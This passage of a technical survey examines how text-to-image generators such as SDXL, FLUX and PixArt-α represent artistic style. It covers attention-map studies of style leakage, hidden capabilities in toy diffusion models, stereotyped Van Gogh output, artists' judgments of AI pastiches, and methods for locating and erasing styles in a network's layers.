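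Xing and colleagues were comparing these models with their own system, Atelier, so they had an interest in finding faults in them. But they finalized the list of faults before they tested Atelier, and human annotators counted the faults.

### Where subject words and style words act

In *The Cow of Rembrandt*, Ferrara, Picascia and Rocchetti (2025) looked for leakage between style and subject matter inside the image generator SDXL rather than in its pictures. They paired each of 80 everyday subjects, such as a giraffe or a bed, with each of 23 artists and 27 movements, phrased each pair four ways, and ran the resulting 16,000 prompts through the model.

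Ferrara and colleagues added up the cross-attention shares, which set how much each location in the picture draws on each word of the prompt:

$$D_k(x,y)=\sum_{t,i,l}F^{(i)}_{t,k,l}(x,y)$$

Here $F$ is the share of word $k$ at location $(x,y)$, and the sum runs over denoising steps $t$, blocks of layers $i$ and attention heads $l$, which are parallel copies of the calculation within a layer. The result is a map of where the word had influence, on a scale from 0 to 1. They kept the locations with a value of at least 0.4, which gave a region $R_C$ for the subject word and a region $R_S$ for the style word, and computed the overlap:

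$$\text{IoU}_{CS}=\frac{|R_C\cap R_S|}{|R_C\cup R_S|}$$

If the subject's region covers 30 per cent of the picture, the style's region covers 50 per cent and they share 10 per cent, the overlap is 10/70, or about 0.14. Any two words of a prompt overlap somewhat. So Ferrara and colleagues also calculated the average overlap between either of these two words and the rest of the prompt, including small words like "of", and took the difference:

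$$\Delta=\text{mIoU}_B-\text{IoU}_{CS}$$

If the other pairs averaged 0.40, $\Delta$ would be 0.26. A positive $\Delta$ means that subject and style act on more separate regions than words in the prompt usually do.

On average, $\Delta$ was clearly positive. For the prompt "a painting of a giraffe in the Analytical Cubism style", "giraffe" mainly affected the animal, while "Analytical Cubism" mainly affected the rest of the picture. In many other pictures, the style words also mostly affected background and texture.

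The average differed widely between artists. Dürer had the highest (0.35), followed by Sargent (0.33). Van Gogh's was only 0.12, and it varied so much between prompts that the two regions must have overlapped more than usual for some subjects. Only Rembrandt's was negative (−0.07). When Ferrara and colleagues asked SDXL for a cow in his style, it produced a cow wearing clothes, and the word "Rembrandt" acted partly on the clothes. A carrot in the style of Raphael Kirchner, who mostly painted women, came with a woman. The researchers suggest that a subject that often appears with a style may become part of that style for the model.

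$\Delta$ does not measure how well the model has grasped each artist's style. A style applies to the whole picture, so the giraffe in a cubist painting should be cubist too. If the style word affects only the background, the model may have failed to apply the style to the giraffe. Van Gogh's low value could mean that his name added his favourite objects, or that it applied his brushstrokes to the subject as well as the sky, as a concept of his style should. The maps cannot distinguish these explanations because they show where a word affects the image, but not how.

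They may also exaggerate the separation. Because the shares at each location add up to one, a location that draws heavily on "giraffe" has less left for "Cubism", regardless of what the network has learned. The comparison with other words only partly corrects for this. The text encoder also mixes information between words, so the vector for "Cubism" may contain something about the giraffe. The clothed cow and the woman with the carrot are better evidence than the averages because the leakage is visible in the picture.

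### Concepts that ordinary prompts don't bring out

Leakage can occur either because the network has no separate concept of the style or because the prompt fails to activate the concept it has. Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied the difference between these cases with a task simple enough to control completely.

In one experiment, researchers trained small diffusion models on pictures of circles that were either red or blue and either large or small. The models received numbers for colour and size instead of a written prompt. The training set contained large red, large blue and small red circles, but no small blue ones. A network should be able to produce a small blue circle only if it had learned colour and size as separate concepts, rather than just three kinds of picture.

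When asked for a small blue circle early in training, the networks produced images close to one of the familiar kinds. After about 8,000 training steps, some of the five runs produced small blue circles nearly every time, while others still failed.

Park and colleagues then tried two other ways of producing the picture. They either added the component for "blue" directly to the network's activations or exaggerated the colour in the request by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7). Both methods worked in all five runs from about step 6,000, but neither did before that.

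The same intervention failed on earlier versions of the network, so the network itself must have changed. This is evidence that the intervention did not supply the missing concept. Park and colleagues also took the part of a finished network that processes the request and put it into earlier versions. This enabled the network to produce small blue circles from roughly the point in training when the other two methods began to work. Later training therefore seems mainly to have connected the request to an ability the network already had.

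The same thing happened with photographs of celebrities. One network never learned to produce women in hats from ordinary requests, even after 2 million steps, but an intervention on its activations made it produce them from about step 500,000. So a failed picture doesn't prove that a concept is absent, although the concept apparently was absent in the first 6,000 steps with the circles.

Another experiment by Park and colleagues suggests how a style could become tied to a subject. People seldom write that a strawberry is red, and a leading image generator of the time produced a red strawberry when the prompt asked for a yellow one. To reproduce the problem, they trained networks on red circles, blue circles and red triangles, and deleted the word "red" from some of the triangles' captions. With no deletions, the networks could produce a blue triangle, although the training images included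 none. As the share of deletions rose, the triangle turned purple, and when the word was always missing, it was red. With half the captions incomplete, three of five runs failed to produce blue triangles, but exaggerating the colour in the request made all five succeed.

Captions for Van Gogh's paintings probably have similar gaps. Many will give his name and a title without mentioning the cypresses or the sky, so training does little to make the network separate them from his name. This is only an analogy, because a style has many aspects, while Park and colleagues' concepts had two values each. But it would explain the cypresses that GPT-Image-2 adds and the woman beside Kirchner's carrot.

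### Van Gogh's style or a stereotype

Van Gogh's style changed several times, so researchers can test whether a generator has learned more than his most famous style. Xing and colleagues asked for the same scene in the styles of his Paris, Arles, Saint-Rémy and Auvers periods. FLUX and GPT-Image-2 gave all four the same swirling strokes and saturated blue-yellow palette. When Claude, Anthropic's language model, wrote the prompts for Nano Banana Pro, the pictures had the storm clouds of *Wheatfield under Thunderclouds* for every period.

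Xing and colleagues also measured how far the pictures were from authentic paintings of the requested period, using a network that compares styles. All six generators came closest when asked for the Saint-Rémy period, when Van Gogh painted *The Starry Night*, and were furthest off when asked for the Paris period. For GPT-Image-2, the distances were 69 for Saint-Rémy and 84 for Paris. This order would be expected if every request produced a Saint-Rémy picture. But Atelier, which Xing and colleagues designed to respect the periods, had the same order, so some of the difference may come from the reference paintings. The visible sameness of the pictures is better evidence, although the examples were selected.

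The training data offer a plausible reason for the sameness. Van Gogh made roughly 860 oil paintings, according to Xing and colleagues, and Verma and colleagues estimated that the training data include 213,000 pictures of his work. That averages about 250 pictures per painting, though they surely aren't evenly spread. A network that learns to predict captioned pictures will do best by associating "Van Gogh" with the paintings that people reproduce most.

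Whether the result is a concept of Van Gogh's style depends on how style is defined. If a style is a shared look, the generators do have such a concept, and it matches what many people mean by "a Van Gogh". The look changes with the name in the prompt and can be applied to many subjects, so it could meet several of the criteria for a representation. On Wollheim's account, style depends on the painter's dispositions, and Van Gogh's led him to paint quite differently in Paris and in Saint-Rémy. A generator that gives both periods the same look has captured at most one of his styles. It is fair to call this a stereotype, as long as the word doesn't imply that nothing inside the network corresponds to the look.

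The other periods may still be in the weights, as the small blue circles were. Atelier provides some evidence of this. It uses existing generators, but first lists what to keep in the scene, what to change and which clichés to avoid. With GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro as its image models, it reduced the share of pictures with at least one unrequested feature from 77 and 70 per cent respectively to 52 per cent. Atelier also looks up information about real paintings and chooses among several attempts, so the improvement isn't purely due to better prompting. Having Claude rewrite the prompts barely changed GPT-Image-2's figure (76 per cent) and raised Nano Banana Pro's to 77.

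A cleaner test would use a prompt that describes the muted colours and brushwork of the Paris period without naming Van Gogh. If a generator can produce that look from the description, it lacks only the link between the look and the words "Van Gogh in Paris".

### Imitating living artists from an example

A generator can't rely on a famous style if the artist isn't famous and the user supplies the style as a picture. For *The Art That Poses Back*, Dinu, Mihail and colleagues (2026) collected three works from each of twelve contemporary artists, uploaded each work to ChatGPT, and asked for two new works in the artist's style but with a "different composition and concept". *Back to Back with a Copy* (Dinu, Mihail and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by most of the same researchers, repeated the test with Google's Nano Banana model. Because the originals were part of the input, these studies test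 whether a system can separate style from subject in an example, not whether its weights contain the artist's style.

Both studies used five networks to compare the originals with the pastiches. The distance is one minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, so a lower distance means the two are more alike. The artists also graded the pastiches from 1 to 10.

| | ChatGPT | Google's model |
|---|---|---|
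| Distance in texture and colour | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Distance in meaning | 0.197 | 0.167 |
| Distance in features used to classify style | 0.454 | 0.441 |
| Distance in fine detail and composition | 0.463 | 0.461 |
| Distance in perceptual features | 0.674 | 0.699 |
| Artists' recognition of their own style | 3.58 | 4.99 |

Dinu and colleagues infer from the first study that the pastiches matched texture and colour but failed to reproduce the composition. The distances are weak evidence for this. The prompt asked for a different composition, so a large distance may mean that ChatGPT followed the prompt. The distances also come from different networks, which scale them differently, so 0.063 in one may be no closer than 0.463 in another. Frochte's check on the CSD score would help here too, by showing how far apart two real works by the same artist are and how far apart works by different artists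 are.

The artists' judgments are more informative, particularly their comments. Ion Grigorescu had meant his painting *Măriuca* to look unfinished, but ChatGPT's version was finished almost everywhere, and he thought only the bedcover was in the right spirit. Tom Chamberlain, who draws by erasing and redrawing the same marks until the surface becomes almost ethereal, thought the imitation needed "more hand, more touch". Both artists found that the imitations lacked something that depends on how and why the artist works, which is also central to style in Wollheim's account and in Hopkins and Riggle's.

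Ciprian Mureșan's *Pioneers* shows communist youths as rebels and villains to mock Romanian propaganda of the 1980s. ChatGPT and Google's model both kept the subject but removed the mockery by turning the youths into ordinary patriotic drummers. This is also a failure of style by Goodman's definition, because what a work expresses can be part of its style.

Elements of other works also leaked into the pastiches. Google's model sometimes produced images resembling Egon Schiele's work or Grant Wood's *American Gothic*, as if a famous work in its weights had displaced the uploaded example. One of ChatGPT's pastiches of Philip Patkowitsch contained a version of Grigorescu's *Măriuca*, presumably because the researchers had uploaded that painting earlier.

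The higher grade for Google's model is a sign of progress, but the improvement may come partly from copying. Patkowitsch said its pictures presented his works better "but just because it is using parts of the original image". The grades come from only twelve artists, most of them from the same gallery. The artists knew the pictures were AI-generated and had no pastiches by human artists to compare them with.

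### Attributes, relations and a bet

Early generators handled style better than other parts of a prompt. Marcus and Davis (2022), in *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, judged from published examples that the model reliably followed instructions about style. But when a caption described an object's features, the model could apply them to the wrong object.

A likely reason is that a style usually applies to the whole picture. For "a capybara in the style of Van Gogh", the network doesn't have to match the style to a particular object, whereas for "a red cube on top of a blue cube" it has to match each color to the right cube, because the same elements could also make a blue cube on top of a red one. A generator that identified the elements of a prompt but not how they fit together could therefore do well on the usual examples of premise 1. It would have more trouble with a capybara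 in Van Gogh's style next to a lighthouse in Hokusai's.

The first DALL-E had the same difficulty. OpenAI's launch post gives the example of a hedgehog wearing a red hat, yellow gloves, a blue shirt and green pants, and reports that success with such captions could depend on the phrasing. *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022) tested DALL-E 2 on 15 basic relations, such as one object being in, on or under another. The 169 human raters judged that only about 22 per cent of the images matched their prompts.

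DALL-E 3 did much better. Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, used nearly the same prompts and found that for "in", "on" and "near", an average of more than 80 per cent of raters accepted a picture, compared with fewer than 40 per cent for DALL-E 2. Scores fell when a prompt reversed the roles, as in "a rabbit chasing a tiger", or contained two relations. Fu and colleagues attribute the lower scores on reversed prompts to the rarity of such scenes in the training data. Their evidence is thin, because the correlation between a prompt's probability under a language model and how well the picture matched the prompt was only 0.09.

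In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2025) recounts a bet he made with a reader in June 2022 that image models would, within three years, master prompts that combine a style with several objects. One of the five prompts called for a library scene in stained glass, in which a raven perches on a woman's shoulder and holds a key in its mouth. A model had to get three of the five right in at least one of ten attempts. The best model of June 2022 got none right, DALL-E 3 got two in January 2024, and GPT-4o got all five in June 2025. Gwern Branwen, the judge, agreed that Alexander had won.

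Alexander thinks this supports his view that "real understanding" is only matching deeper patterns. He also reports that GPT-4o failed on a harder prompt, and he compares this failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus accepts that Alexander won the bet but not that the models have mastered composition. In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus (2025) objects that prompts published years earlier may have entered the training data, and that many different mechanisms can produce the same output. Within minutes he found new failures, including a row of five characters in which a person who should have had one arm had two, and a bear that should have had three heads had two. He predicts that such examples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

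Memorised prompts can't explain all the progress, since Marcus himself reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a new scene of a scientist at a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball resting on it. His argument about mechanisms is stronger, and it resembles Shea's example of a frog whose many separate reflexes could pass for one general ability. But the argument also applies to failures. Park and colleagues' networks failed on ordinary requests even after learning to combine colour and size, so Marcus's bear example is weak evidence about GPT-4o's internal mechanisms.

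The problem has nearly disappeared on older tests. Scores on GenEval, which checks whether pictures have the right objects, numbers, colours and positions, rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90 (Hu, Bell and Zheng, *GenOlympiad*, 2026). *EPIC* (2026) calls the test substantially saturated and gives examples of pictures that the test's automatic grader marked wrong but GPT-5.5 judged correct. Some models still find relations harder than attributes. In *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026), Google's Nano Banana scored 78 on prompts with several attributes and 73 on prompts with several relations.

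Hu and colleagues collected 801 deliberately hard prompts, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing at the setting sun. A picture counts only if it meets every condition. Nano Banana Pro, the best image model they tested, scored 23.9 out of 100, and GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9. These scores fit Marcus's prediction so far, though they don't measure how often the models fail on everyday prompts.

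Much of the difficulty is in working out what to draw. When the language model GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose from 14.9 to 33.0. On prompts that require a calculation, such as the one about the dice, it rose from 6.5 to 55.8, presumably because the language model had done the calculation. GPT-6 Astra, which wrote code to draw the pictures, scored 40.5 overall, though its pictures were less attractive. On perspective and other spatial tasks, GPT-Image-2.5's score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 after the prompts were rewritten, so those failures are harder to blame on the wording of the prompt.

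## Where in the weights a style is held

An image generator that can paint a capybara in Van Gogh's style must have weights that translate his name into the visual features of that style. Researchers look for these weights by changing one part of the network at a time and checking whether the style appears or disappears. A useful starting point is a small network whose designers chose in advance where to store each style.

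### A network with a slot for each painting

Early networks for fast style transfer could repaint any photograph in a single pass, but each learned the style of only one painting. Dumoulin, Shlens and Kudlur (2016) thought this was wasteful, because many Impressionist paintings have similar brushstrokes and differ mainly in colour. In *A Learned Representation For Artistic Style*, they built one network for many paintings.

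The network normalises each of its channels by subtracting its average over the picture, $\mu$, and dividing by its standard deviation, $\sigma$. It then multiplies the result by a scale $\gamma_s$ and adds a shift $\beta_s$, both of which depend on the chosen painting $s$:

$$z=\gamma_s\left(\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}\right)+\beta_s$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a channel responds to thick diagonal strokes and its responses have an average and standard deviation of 2. A response of 4 becomes 1 after normalisation. If a painting full of such strokes has a scale of 3 and a shift of 0.5, the output is 3.5. If a smoothly finished painting has a scale of 0.2 and no shift, the output is 0.2, and the strokes have little effect on later layers.

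The network has a table of scales and shifts, with one row for each painting. All the other weights are the same for every painting. Each row contains about 3,000 of the network's parameters, or 0.2 per cent of a total of about 1.6 million. To change the style, the program picks a different row.

Dumoulin and colleagues trained one such network on ten paintings by Monet and another on 32 very different works. The Monet network matched the paintings' styles about as well as ten separate networks did, but preserved the content of the photographs slightly less well. They then added Monet's *Plum Trees in Blossom* to the network with 32 works by training only a new row and keeping the shared weights fixed. After 5,000 training steps, the results were comparable to those of a network trained from scratch for 40,000 steps.

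This network is designed to keep each style in its own row, so deleting a row removes one style and leaves the others intact. But each of these styles is the look of a single painting, as measured by its Gram matrices, so Monet has ten styles in one network and an eleventh in the other. And a row of 3,000 numbers is useless without the shared weights that it adjusts. Dumoulin and colleagues suggest that the shared weights may encode "elements of style", which each row strengthens or weakens, but they didn't test this. They also found that a pruned network gave similar pictures, so the original may simply have had more capacity than the task required.

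A year later, Ghiasi, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the structure of a real-time, arbitrary neural artistic stylization network*, trained a network on about 80,000 paintings to compute the scales and shifts from a picture of a painting. The method also worked on paintings outside the training set. A new painting's style has no row in any table, so the weights don't contain it in the way the earlier network's weights contained *Plum Trees in Blossom*. The network can still produce it once a user supplies the picture, which shows that a network can produce a style without having stored anything specific to that style.

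### Corrupting the prompt and restoring one layer

Stable Diffusion has no table of styles, so researchers have to search its weights for them. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) did this in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*. They adapted causal tracing, which others had used to look for facts in language models, to work on prompts such as "a bicycle in the style of Van Gogh".

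1. Generate the picture normally and save the activations of every layer at every denoising step.
2. Generate it again after adding random noise to the vectors for "Van Gogh". The style disappears.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but replace the activations of one layer with the saved ones, at every step.
4. Check whether the style has come back, and do the same for each of the other layers.

They used CLIP to score how well the pictures fit the caption. If $x_{\text{corr}}$ is the corrupted picture, $x_{\text{rest}}$ is the picture with one layer restored and $c$ is the original caption, the effect of the layer is

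$$\big|\,\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{rest}},c)-\text{CLIP}(x_{\text{corr}},c)\,\big|$$

The experiment used 560 captions that combined 80 everyday objects with seven styles, those of six painters, including Monet, and the Baroque. It was repeated for objects, colours and actions.

In the U-Net, many layers could each restore style, and more of them were in the later part of the network than in the earlier or middle part. The first self-attention layer, in which parts of the picture draw information from one another, could restore style but not objects, colours or actions. The cross-attention layers, through which the prompt enters, mostly had little effect.

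In the text encoder, by contrast, only one of the states that Basu and colleagues tried restored the style: the output of the first self-attention layer at the last token of the artist's name. But the same state also restored objects, colours and actions, so it looks more like a point through which the meaning of any name has to pass than a store of styles.

The U-Net result also needs careful interpretation, because causal tracing copies activations, not weights. Halfway through the normal run, the unfinished picture already has some of Van Gogh's brushwork, and the saved activations reflect that. Copying them into the corrupted run can therefore transfer brushwork that has already formed. Basu and colleagues also added noise to the whole prompt, and restoring certain layers still produced something close to the original picture. This is evidence that the restored activations carried much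 of the picture. A layer that restores the style must carry information about it at that moment, but the weights that produced the information could be elsewhere.

### Swapping the prompt in a few layers

Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found the single decisive state in the text encoder again in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They did not find it in SDXL, which has two text encoders, or in DeepFloyd, which uses a different kind of encoder. They concluded that the state occurs only when a generator relies on a single CLIP encoder. In the U-Net of SDXL, only about 5 per cent of the layers could restore what the corruption had removed, and in DeepFloyd they found no layer with a strong effect.

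They therefore turned to a simpler experiment. In a normal run, every cross-attention layer receives the same encoded prompt. They gave most of the layers "a house in the style of Van Gogh" and a few adjacent ones a prompt without his name, such as "a painting". If the style disappeared, those few layers controlled it. A model with $M$ layers has $M-m+1$ groups of $m$ adjacent layers. They tested only these groups because testing every possible group would have taken far too long, so they would have missed controlling layers that weren't next to each other.

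In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the eighth and ninth cross-attention layers controlled style, and the sixth and seventh controlled objects. In SDXL, which has 70 such layers, the 45th to 47th controlled style and the 15th to 19th controlled objects. Five people compared 132 pairs of pictures from several models, with one picture in each pair made with the swap and one without, and confirmed the change about 93 per cent of the time.

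OpenJourney, a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that its makers trained further on pictures from Midjourney, had the same controlling layers as the original. Basu and colleagues take this as a sign that the location depends more on a network's design than on its training pictures. This is weak evidence, because OpenJourney started from the original's weights and the further training may not have required the location to change. In DeepFloyd, the location depended on the particular prompt, not on whether the prompt concerned a style, an object or a fact.

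The cross-attention layers seemed unimportant in the 2023 experiments, but a few of them controlled style in the 2024 experiments. These findings are compatible because the experiments tested different things. Causal tracing finds layers that can restore the style on their own, while swapping prompts finds layers that are necessary for the artist's name to have an effect. A layer can be necessary in this way and still be unable to recreate the style alone.

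Basu and colleagues also examined individual neurons in the controlling layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They compared activations for prompts with and without an artist's name, then switched off the neurons whose activations differed most. Switching off 50 or 100 of the 1,280 neurons removed much of the style. Switching off more removed more of the style but also lowered the quality of the pictures. They suggest that the same neurons carry information about other things, as one would expect in a distributed representation.

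### Four blocks for most artists, twelve for Van Gogh

Newer generators use diffusion transformers, which are long stacks of similar blocks. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, searched three of these models, PixArt-α, FLUX and SANA. Their test set included the styles of 1,108 artists from WikiArt, compared with the seven styles tested in 2023.

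They first measured how much the artist's name contributes to the picture in each block. For a location $i$ in the picture and a token $j$ of the prompt, the contribution is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j}=\Big\|\sum_h a^h_{i,j}\,v^h_j\,W^h_o\Big\|$$

Here $h$ runs over the attention heads, $a^h_{i,j}$ is the share of attention that the location gives to the token, $v^h_j$ is the token's value vector, and $W^h_o$ is the matrix that turns that vector into a change in the picture's state. Ferrara and colleagues mapped only the attention shares. This measure also includes the size of the change the token makes, so a token that gets a lot of attention but changes little scores low.

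Zarei and colleagues averaged the contribution over locations and prompts, ranked the blocks, and replaced the prompt in the top-ranked blocks with one that left out the artist. They used the CSD score to judge whether the style was gone.

In PixArt-α, changing the prompt in four of its 28 blocks was enough for about 80 per cent of the artists. Picasso's style typically needed six to eight blocks, and Van Gogh's needed about twelve, or more than 40 per cent of the network. The styles of Patrick Caulfield, who painted flat areas of colour with black outlines, and James Turrell, who works with light, needed very few.

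The figure of 80 per cent depends on the threshold for counting a style as present. In a separate comparison, changing the prompt in the six top-ranked blocks lowered the average CSD score only from 0.85 to 0.78. Zarei and colleagues also tried every group of six adjacent blocks, and the most effective group lowered the score to 0.77. On average, then, the pictures stayed quite similar in style. The score also distinguishes poorly between artists of the same tradition, as Frochte found with authentic paintings, which adds to the uncertainty about individual artists. The ordering of artists is probably more reliable than the exact number of blocks for each.

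Zarei and colleagues grouped the artists by number of blocks and used the language model GPT-4o to look for what the styles in each group had in common. According to GPT-4o's output, abstract and simple styles needed fewer blocks, and detailed or heavily textured ones needed more. The paper's example pictures fit this pattern, but a language model asked to find a pattern in a list of painters will usually produce one. The number of blocks could also depend partly on fame. Van Gogh, Monet and Picasso are among the most reproduced painters, so a network has been trained on their work in many more contexts than Caulfield's.

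### What the blocks of FLUX do

FLUX has 57 blocks. The first 19 process the text and the picture with separate weights, and the other 38 process both together with the same weights. In *SplitFlux*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) swapped prompts in different ranges of blocks and counted how often the resulting picture matched the new prompt. Each count is based on 100 pictures.

| Blocks that received the new prompt | Object changed | Colour changed |
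|---|---|---|
| 1 to 19 | 0% | 0% |
| 20 to 57 | 100% | 100% |
| 20 to 29 | 100% | 0% |
| 30 to 57 | 0% | 95% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that blocks 20 to 29 control content and the later ones control style. But the prompts in their style test differed only in a colour word, as in a photo of a red object and a photo of a blue one. Colour is part of style, but a generator that changed an object's colour in block 40 might handle brushwork or composition somewhere else. The experiment supports a division between objects and colours, but extending that division to artists' styles is a guess.

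The division was less clear in their next experiment. They trained a small set of extra weights on one picture so that blocks 20 to 29 would reproduce its subject without its style. The subject came out distorted. Including blocks 30 to 32 made it more faithful but also brought in more of the style. Lai and Wang (2026), in *AnyStyle*, place the boundary at the same point in FLUX and train their own style weights only on the later blocks, but they call the division "only partially valid in practice" because content and style remain entangled throughout.

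Information from the prompt may also take a less direct route than these methods assume. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) studied generators that wrap the user's prompt in a fixed template. In the first layer, meaning passes from the prompt to the picture. In the second, the object's identity passes from the picture to the template's tokens, which preserve it while later layers generate the picture. The paper traced only objects, but if styles take a similar route, measuring how much the picture draws on the words "Van Gogh" in each layer would miss information that had already moved to the template's tokens.

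Researchers have recently extended the search to generators that aren't diffusion models, such as Infinity, which predicts a very coarse version of the picture first and then adds finer detail. In *Localizing Concepts in Visual Autoregressive Models*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts by layer, level of detail and position in the picture. Their test set of 1,467 concepts includes 516 artists and 80 other styles, but they measured removal mainly on nudity and violence. For concepts of that kind, nearly 95 per cent of the signal they intercepted was in the two coarsest of ten levels. Brushwork is unlikely to follow the same pattern, because a picture that coarse can't show brushstrokes, but a painter's palette or typical layout might.

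They also tested how many of the places they had found should be changed. Changing only the top 1 per cent left traces of the concept, while changing 10 per cent damaged unrelated parts of the picture. They chose 5 per cent as a compromise between these two errors, so the figure does not measure how much room a concept takes up.

### Does a small addition find a style or create one?

Researchers can also learn what the weights contain by testing how little they have to add before a generator can produce a particular style.

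The smallest common addition is a single new word. In textual inversion, a method that Rinon Gal and colleagues introduced in 2022, a user supplies a few pictures in some style and a program invents a word for it. All the weights stay fixed. The program adjusts only the vector $v$ that stands for the new word, so that the generator gets better at removing noise from the user's pictures:

$$v^{*}=\underset{v}{\mathrm{argmin}}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\,\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\tau(y_v))\|^2\,\right]$$

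This is the usual training objective for a diffusion model, except that $y_v$ is a prompt containing the new word and the weights $\theta$ don't change. Afterwards, the user can put the word into other prompts, such as one for a capybara. According to Lai and Wang, a later method called InST uses the same idea to learn a painting's style as a vector for style transfer.

If this works for an artist whom the generator couldn't imitate by name, the generator could already produce the look and lacked only the link to the name. This might be the case for the artists in Verma and colleagues' study who had too few training pictures to be imitated. Similarly, Park and colleagues' networks could make small blue circles but failed to do so on an ordinary request.

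Textual inversion is good evidence that the components of an artist's style are in the weights, but weaker evidence that the generator had already represented the style as a unit. The program chose the several hundred numbers in the vector to fit the user's pictures, so they also contain information about the style. An invented word may simply specify a combination of strokes, colours and shapes that the generator had never put together before. Ghiasi and colleagues' network could likewise produce the style of an unfamiliar painting from numbers computed for that painting.

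Low-rank adapters, usually called LoRAs, do change the weights, but in a restricted way. If $W$ is one of the generator's weight matrices, the program leaves it fixed and learns two thin matrices whose product it adds:

$$W'=W+BA$$

If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers. With a rank of 4, $B$ has 1,000 rows and 4 columns, and $A$ has 4 rows and 1,000 columns, so the adapter contains only 8,000 numbers. But the adapter's output depends on only four directions in the layer's input.

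B-LoRA uses adapters to separate a single picture's content from its style. Its designers identified blocks in SDXL that seemed to control one or the other, then trained adapters for those blocks together. A user can apply the style adapter alone to another subject. Lai and Wang report that the original picture's subject often leaks into the result, because whole blocks are too coarse a unit for separating content from style.

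Adapters are small only in comparison with the generator. Yang and colleagues count 56 million numbers in B-LoRA's adapter and about 44 million in their own, which they also train on one picture. Either adapter has less than half of one per cent as many numbers as FLUX has weights (12 billion). At four bytes each, 44 million numbers take up about 175 megabytes, many times more than the training picture, so an adapter of this size could in principle store the picture outright. If it produces a style that the generator couldn't make before, the style may well be in the adapter. Training the adapter on only some of the blocks narrows down where an addition can work, but is only weak evidence of where the generator kept its own styles.

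SliderSpace, a method that Rohit Gandikota and colleagues published in 2025, trains adapters on the variation among pictures that the generator itself made from one prompt. Each adapter becomes a slider that changes the pictures along one direction of that variation, and for a prompt about art, some of the directions correspond to styles. Because the method uses no outside pictures, the generator must already have been able to produce those styles. However, the method uses another network to measure how similar the pictures are, so the directions may reflect that network's way of grouping styles as much as the generator's.

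### Removing a style

If a few layers control a style, changing their weights should remove it. One reason to try this is that some living artists don't want generators to imitate them. The side effects reveal the most about what the weights represent, because they show what else depends on the same weights.

Basu and colleagues used a method that needs no further training. Take the vector $c$ that the text encoder produces for "Van Gogh" and the vector $c'$ for something neutral, such as "painting". A cross-attention layer has a matrix $\hat{W}$ that turns such vectors into keys, and another that turns them into values. The aim is to find a new matrix $W$ that treats "Van Gogh" as the old one treated "painting" but otherwise changes as little as possible. For a list of such pairs, numbered by $i$, this means minimising

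$$\sum_i\|Wc_i-\hat{W}c_i'\|^2+\lambda\,\|W-\hat{W}\|^2$$

where a larger $\lambda$ makes the change more cautious. Both terms are sums of squares, so one can set the derivative to zero and solve for the answer directly:

$$W=\hat{W}\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i c_i'c_i^{T}\Big)\Big(\lambda I+\sum_i c_ic_i^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

To see what this does to other painters, take a single pair. For any other vector $x$, such as the one for "Monet", the formula simplifies to

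$$Wx=\hat{W}x+\frac{c^{T}x}{\lambda+\|c\|^2}\;\hat{W}(c'-c)$$

The last term pushes the layer's output away from Van Gogh and towards a neutral painting. Its size depends on $c^{T}x$, which measures how much the vector $x$ overlaps with Van Gogh's. Suppose Van Gogh's vector has length 1, its overlap with Monet's is 0.6, and $\lambda$ is 0.1. The edit then moves the output for Van Gogh 91 per cent of the way to the neutral output. It moves the output for Monet in the same direction, by 55 per cent of the distance between Van Gogh's original output and the neutral one. The edit doesn't affect a painter whose vector has no overlap with Van Gogh's.

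Increasing $\lambda$ reduces the effect on Monet but also weakens the intended change to Van Gogh. When $\lambda$ is 1, Monet gets only 30 per cent of the push, but Van Gogh moves only halfway. An editor can protect Monet by adding a pair that maps his vector to itself, but must do this for every painter worth protecting, and the pairs interfere with one another if the vectors are similar.

This agrees with Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026), who report in *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* that weak edits leave traces of the concept, strong edits make the pictures worse, and the damage accumulates when an editor removes several concepts in turn. Basu and colleagues (2023) were more optimistic. They removed 50 artists' styles from Stable Diffusion by editing the first self-attention layer of the text encoder, and they show examples in which Monet's style survives the removal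 of Van Gogh's. These examples show that the overlap is sometimes too small to matter, but not how often.

In 2024, edits to the cross-attention layers that control style reduced the match between pictures and artists most in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and OpenJourney, and less in Stable Diffusion 2.1 and SDXL. The edits didn't work well in DeepFloyd. The method changes how the layer treats the last token of a name, but DeepFloyd's text encoder also spreads information about the name over later tokens. The failure therefore doesn't mean that the edited layers had nothing to do with style.

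Zarei and colleagues trained PixArt-α further to remove 30 artists' styles, and compared training all 28 blocks with training only five they had picked for each style. Both methods removed the styles about equally well, but training only five blocks did less harm to related concepts and to the quality of other pictures. The choice of blocks therefore reflected, at least partly, which weights the style depends on. However, they measured removal by a lower CLIP similarity between the pictures and the artist's name, and they consider CLIP less reliable for style than for objects.

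Styles that researchers thought they had erased have often proved recoverable.

### Why a successful edit doesn't locate a style

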